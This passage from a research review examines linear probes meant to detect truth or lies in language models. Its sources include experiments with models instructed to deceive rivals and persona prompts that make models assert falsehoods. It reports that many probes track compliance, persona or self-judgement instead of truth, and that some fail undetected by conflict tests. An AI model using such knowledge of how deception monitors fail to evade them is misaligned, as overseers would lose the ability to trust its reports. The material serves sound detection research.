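of the answers. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was about 0.785. For Gemma-2-9B the rates were 0% and 100%, and the labels were perfectly aliased.

A researcher can measure γ before training anything, because doing so requires only the model's answers. The value of γ also determines how many answers a conflict test needs. Collecting about 25 answers on which the labels disagree takes 25/(1 − γ) answers on average, which is 500 at γ = 0.95 and 2,500 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the labels never disagree, so the researcher has to write different prompts.

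Some probes are trained on prewritten responses instead of the model's own. If the same true fact follows both instructions, the text is always true, so the probe can learn only which instruction was given.

### Retraining the probe for each condition

Aliasing also makes it risky to train a new probe for each condition and compare the scores. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tried 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B. With a new ally-only probe for each wording, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, so small changes in the prompt seemed to invert the model's representation of truth.

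The paper then froze the probe from one wording and applied it to the other 14. The AUROC now ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For the wording where the two probes differed most, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The prompt had changed which of the aliased properties the retrained probe picked up, but the frozen probe still worked.

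Two wordings produced almost the same rate of lying, 80.3% and 80.5%, but had retrained AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080, so the model's behaviour doesn't explain the difference either.

A frozen probe can also mislead. When the researchers applied a mixed probe from the game with a stated bit to the version with the queues, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, though retrained probes were perfect. If they had used only the frozen probe, they might have thought that the model didn't represent the bit at all.

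### Correctness against the model's own judgement

With a model's own answers, correctness is partly aliased with whether the model thinks it is correct. Lu (July 2026) divides answers into four groups:

| | The model judges its answer correct | The model judges its answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | Labels agree | Labels conflict |
| The answer is wrong | Labels conflict | Labels agree |

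Suppose the activation shifts by a when an answer is correct and by −a when it is wrong, and also shifts by b when the model endorses its answer and by −b when it rejects it. The average activations of correct, endorsed answers and wrong, rejected answers then differ by 2a + 2b. A probe trained on this difference can't separate the effect of correctness from the effect of the model's own judgement.

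All four groups together can separate correctness from self-judgement. Among the endorsed answers, the first difference is the average for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. The second is the same difference among the rejected answers. The mean of the two is 2a, which Lu calls the correctness direction. Similarly, averaging the endorsed-minus-rejected differences for correct and wrong answers gives 2b, the self-judgement direction. This method balances the factors as was done earlier for negation, but here the researcher can only observe the confound. Any interaction between correctness and self-judgement cancels out of both directions.

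In a conflict test using the combined direction 2a + 2b, the mean score of wrong but endorsed answers minus that of correct but rejected ones should be 4(|b|² − |a|²). If the difference is positive, self-judgement influences the score more than truth does.

Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematical problems and on questions about which actor played a given film character. Each model answered each question eight times. When a model gave both correct and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model to judge both. Lu then computed the directions in one domain and applied them, unchanged, to the conflicting answers in the other. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before the request for a judgement.

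The last column below shows results for an ordinary difference-of-means probe trained on correct and wrong answers, without any information about self-judgement. The correctness and self-judgement labels are opposites on these answers, so an AUROC below 0.5 for correctness means the probe's ranking follows self-judgement.

| Model | Training → test | Self-judgement direction, AUROC for self-judgement | Correctness direction, AUROC for correctness | Ordinary probe, AUROC for correctness |
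|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.126 |
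| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.314 |

The ordinary probe is inverted in all eight transfers. It would rank confident errors above low-confidence correct answers, even though someone who trained it on correctness labels could reasonably call it a correctness probe.

The correctness direction does hardly any better, which is surprising because Lu built it to exclude self-judgement. On held-out questions from the same domain, the AUROC was also below 0.5 in seven of eight cases, so the reversal isn't limited to transfer. One explanation is that a and b point in similar directions inside the model. The gap on conflicting answers is then proportional to |a|² − a·b, which is negative if the overlap is large enough. Another is that Lu records self-judgement only as yes or no. The model may endorse correct answers more firmly than the wrong ones it also endorses, so the difference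 between them would still include some self-judgement. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding, and it often occurs when they adjust for a quantity such as smoking using only two categories.

The correctness direction carries some information about correctness even where its AUROC is below 0.5. In a regression on all four groups that compared each question only with itself, the direction's score rose with correctness in every transfer (coefficients of 0.10 to 0.23), but it rose more with self-judgement (0.35 to 0.69). This matches the third row of the table of T and S values, where truth has an effect but the confound has a larger one.

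Lu ruled out several other explanations. The self-judgement direction kept its lead after Lu adjusted for the answer's likelihood and length, and after Lu matched the conflicting answers on length. In every transfer, the lead was larger than 95% of the leads from shuffled labels or random directions. The pattern also held on MMLU and TruthfulQA. All 16 combinations of model, training domain and test set had an AUROC above 0.5 for self-judgement and below 0.5 for correctness, though not all of these differences from chance were statistically significant.

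### What the selection of answers does to the result

The sample is far from typical because Lu kept only questions with both correct and wrong answers, and only pairs with two confident judgements. For OLMo-3-7B, 1,584 of 5,549 mathematical problems passed the first filter and 362 passed both.

The first filter removes every question that the model always gets right, where its knowledge is clearest. Its knowledge of the rest is shaky, and the activations may contain little evidence of correctness beyond whether the model itself rates an answer as correct. A probe can't detect an error that the activations don't reflect. The reversal could be weaker on well-known facts, but the model would rarely rate a wrong answer about them as correct, so conflicts would be hard to find.

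The confidence filter removes answers the model is undecided about, which makes the contrast in self-judgement as sharp as possible. The filter strengthens the pattern but doesn't create it. Across 280 cases, one for each layer of each transfer, the self-judgement direction led in 252 with the filter and in 228 in a related analysis that kept all the answers.

A result on conflicting answers also doesn't show how accurate a probe will be in ordinary use. If the labels conflict in 10% of a model's everyday answers, a probe that detects only self-judgement will still classify the other 90% correctly. That could be good enough for measuring the model's confidence, but the probe would miss the false answers that the model judges to be true.

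### Role-play with the prompt held fixed

von Klinski and colleagues (September 2026) used conflict tests on lie detectors, for which the target is the default assistant's belief. They wrote 15 system prompts for personas that reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as the ordinary assistant and once as the persona. With two answers per question and model, this makes 8,916 answers.

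Most older probes separated the true answers from the false ones quite well when each answer followed its own prompt. But in that setup all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the persona. It could also rely partly on likelihood, since the true answer was the more probable one in 83% of pairs.

One test removes the cue in the prompt by placing both answers after the same persona prompt. For example, the flat-earther's prompt precedes both the statement that the Earth is round and the statement that it is flat. This also reverses other cues, because the false answer is now the one the model would naturally give and the one that fits its instructions.

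They added two more conflict tests to the one for likelihood:

- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The false answer matches her belief and the true one doesn't.
- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The false answer to 7 + 6 is "[11]", which obeys, and the true answer is "(13)", which doesn't. In other prompts the required brackets are round, so the shape of the bracket doesn't predict the label.

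The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. All the probes are linear and differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
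| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
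| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Placing both answers after the persona prompt lowered the score of the probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" from 0.901 to 0.328, while the probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt stayed at about 0.90. We'd expect this difference because the system prompt couldn't predict the label in the second probe's training data.

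When both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.991, and seven of the nine older probes did better than under the persona prompt. The drops therefore don't come simply from giving the model answers it didn't write.

### Why nearly every probe failed on compliance

On Llama, eight of the nine older probes scored below chance on compliance, most of them far below. They tended to rank wrong answers that followed instructions above right answers that didn't. The ninth scored 0.956 on compliance, but close to 0 on persona belief and 0.196 on the personas' own prompts, so its direction may simply be reversed much of the time.

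Some of these probes fail because of their training data. If every dishonest example in a dataset breaks a general expectation of honesty, the data do not separate dishonesty from disobedience. The failure of the probe trained on bare statements is harder to explain, because its training data contain no instructions. von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the model itself links the two, because its developers trained it to be honest and a falsehood therefore counts as a kind of disobedience. In the two-variable model, this link corresponds to an overlap between a and b, which confounds the probe's score even when truth and style are uncorrelated in the training data.

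The result depends on the model. On Gemma 3 27B, two of the nine older probes scored above chance on compliance, one of them at 0.989. On Gemma 4 31B, five did, though two were close to 0.5. So the claim that truth probes detect obedience holds for most of the probes tested on Llama, but not for linear probes in general.

### Training data that oppose the confounds

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on true and false statements, their negations, and a third kind of example that they call forced-opposite questions. In these, the system prompt might tell the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The dataset contains both answers, with "Yes" labelled true. The models gave more than 99% of the probability to the obedient, false answer, so these examples oppose truth to likelihood as well as to compliance.

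Under the persona prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. An older probe did better on Gemma 3, scoring 0.934. The new probe scored at least 0.988 on every conflict test on all three models.

As the authors note, the near-perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are not very surprising, because the training data were designed around these confounds. The score under the persona prompt is stronger evidence, because the training data contain no role-play. But in that test, as in the forced-opposite questions, the false answer is both likely and follows the instructions.

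The three kinds of example have equal weight. If a false reply to "Please state a fact" counts as disobedient, compliance agrees with truth in two-thirds of the training data, which gives a correlation of about 0.33. A difference-of-means probe trained on this data would still partly track compliance. Logistic regression, which they used, can learn from the examples where compliance and truth disagree and reduce its weight on compliance further. The data may therefore not need to be perfectly balanced, as long as it has plenty of these examples.

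Their step-by-step comparison shows how much each change contributed on Llama:

| Probe | Same persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Bare statements, end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat replies, end-of-turn token | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Chat replies plus forced-opposite questions | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement under the persona prompt came from reading the activations at a different token, the marker that ends the model's turn. The forced-opposite questions improved the persona result less, but they completely reversed the result on compliance. The two tests appear to measure different things, since scores on the two have a correlation of only about 0.06 across the nine older probes on Llama.

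### Passing the tests and failing anyway

The results on Gemma 4 show most clearly why it is risky to rely on a list of conflict tests. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also had an AUROC of 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt, but it scored 0.171 under the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other undiscovered confounds.

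The follow-up question itself may cause the inversion. This probe uses activations from the model's reply to "Did you lie?", and a model playing a flat-earther may treat the statement that the Earth is round as a lie. The persona-belief test wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because the model reads a description of Nora's opinion but doesn't have to defend it. On Llama, the same probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991 when the assistant prompt replaced the persona prompt and the answers stayed the same, which fits this explanation.

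Even when the prompt is held fixed, the two answers in a pair can differ in tone as well as truth. In one pair, the assistant's answer about the Moon landing cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while the conspiracy theorist's begins with "It's obvious that the government faked" it. A probe that gave higher scores to the assistant's usual style could therefore do well under the persona prompt. The new probe can't have learned this from its training data, where true and false replies share the same templates, but it could still respond to a related property of the model's activations. A baseline using only the wording of the 1,486 pairs would show how much of the probe's performance wording could explain.

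Fictional personas were the hardest for the new probe on all three models. For the British wizard from Harry Potter, its AUROC under the persona prompt was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3, compared with 0.992 for the conspiracy theorist on Gemma 3. The authors suggest that models were trained on so much text about these invented worlds that facts within the fiction have become entangled with facts about the real world. If so, truth in fiction is a further confound that the probe's training data would have to oppose. Expectation-inverted lying, where the user asks for falsehoods, is another, because the expected answer is again the opposite of the true one.
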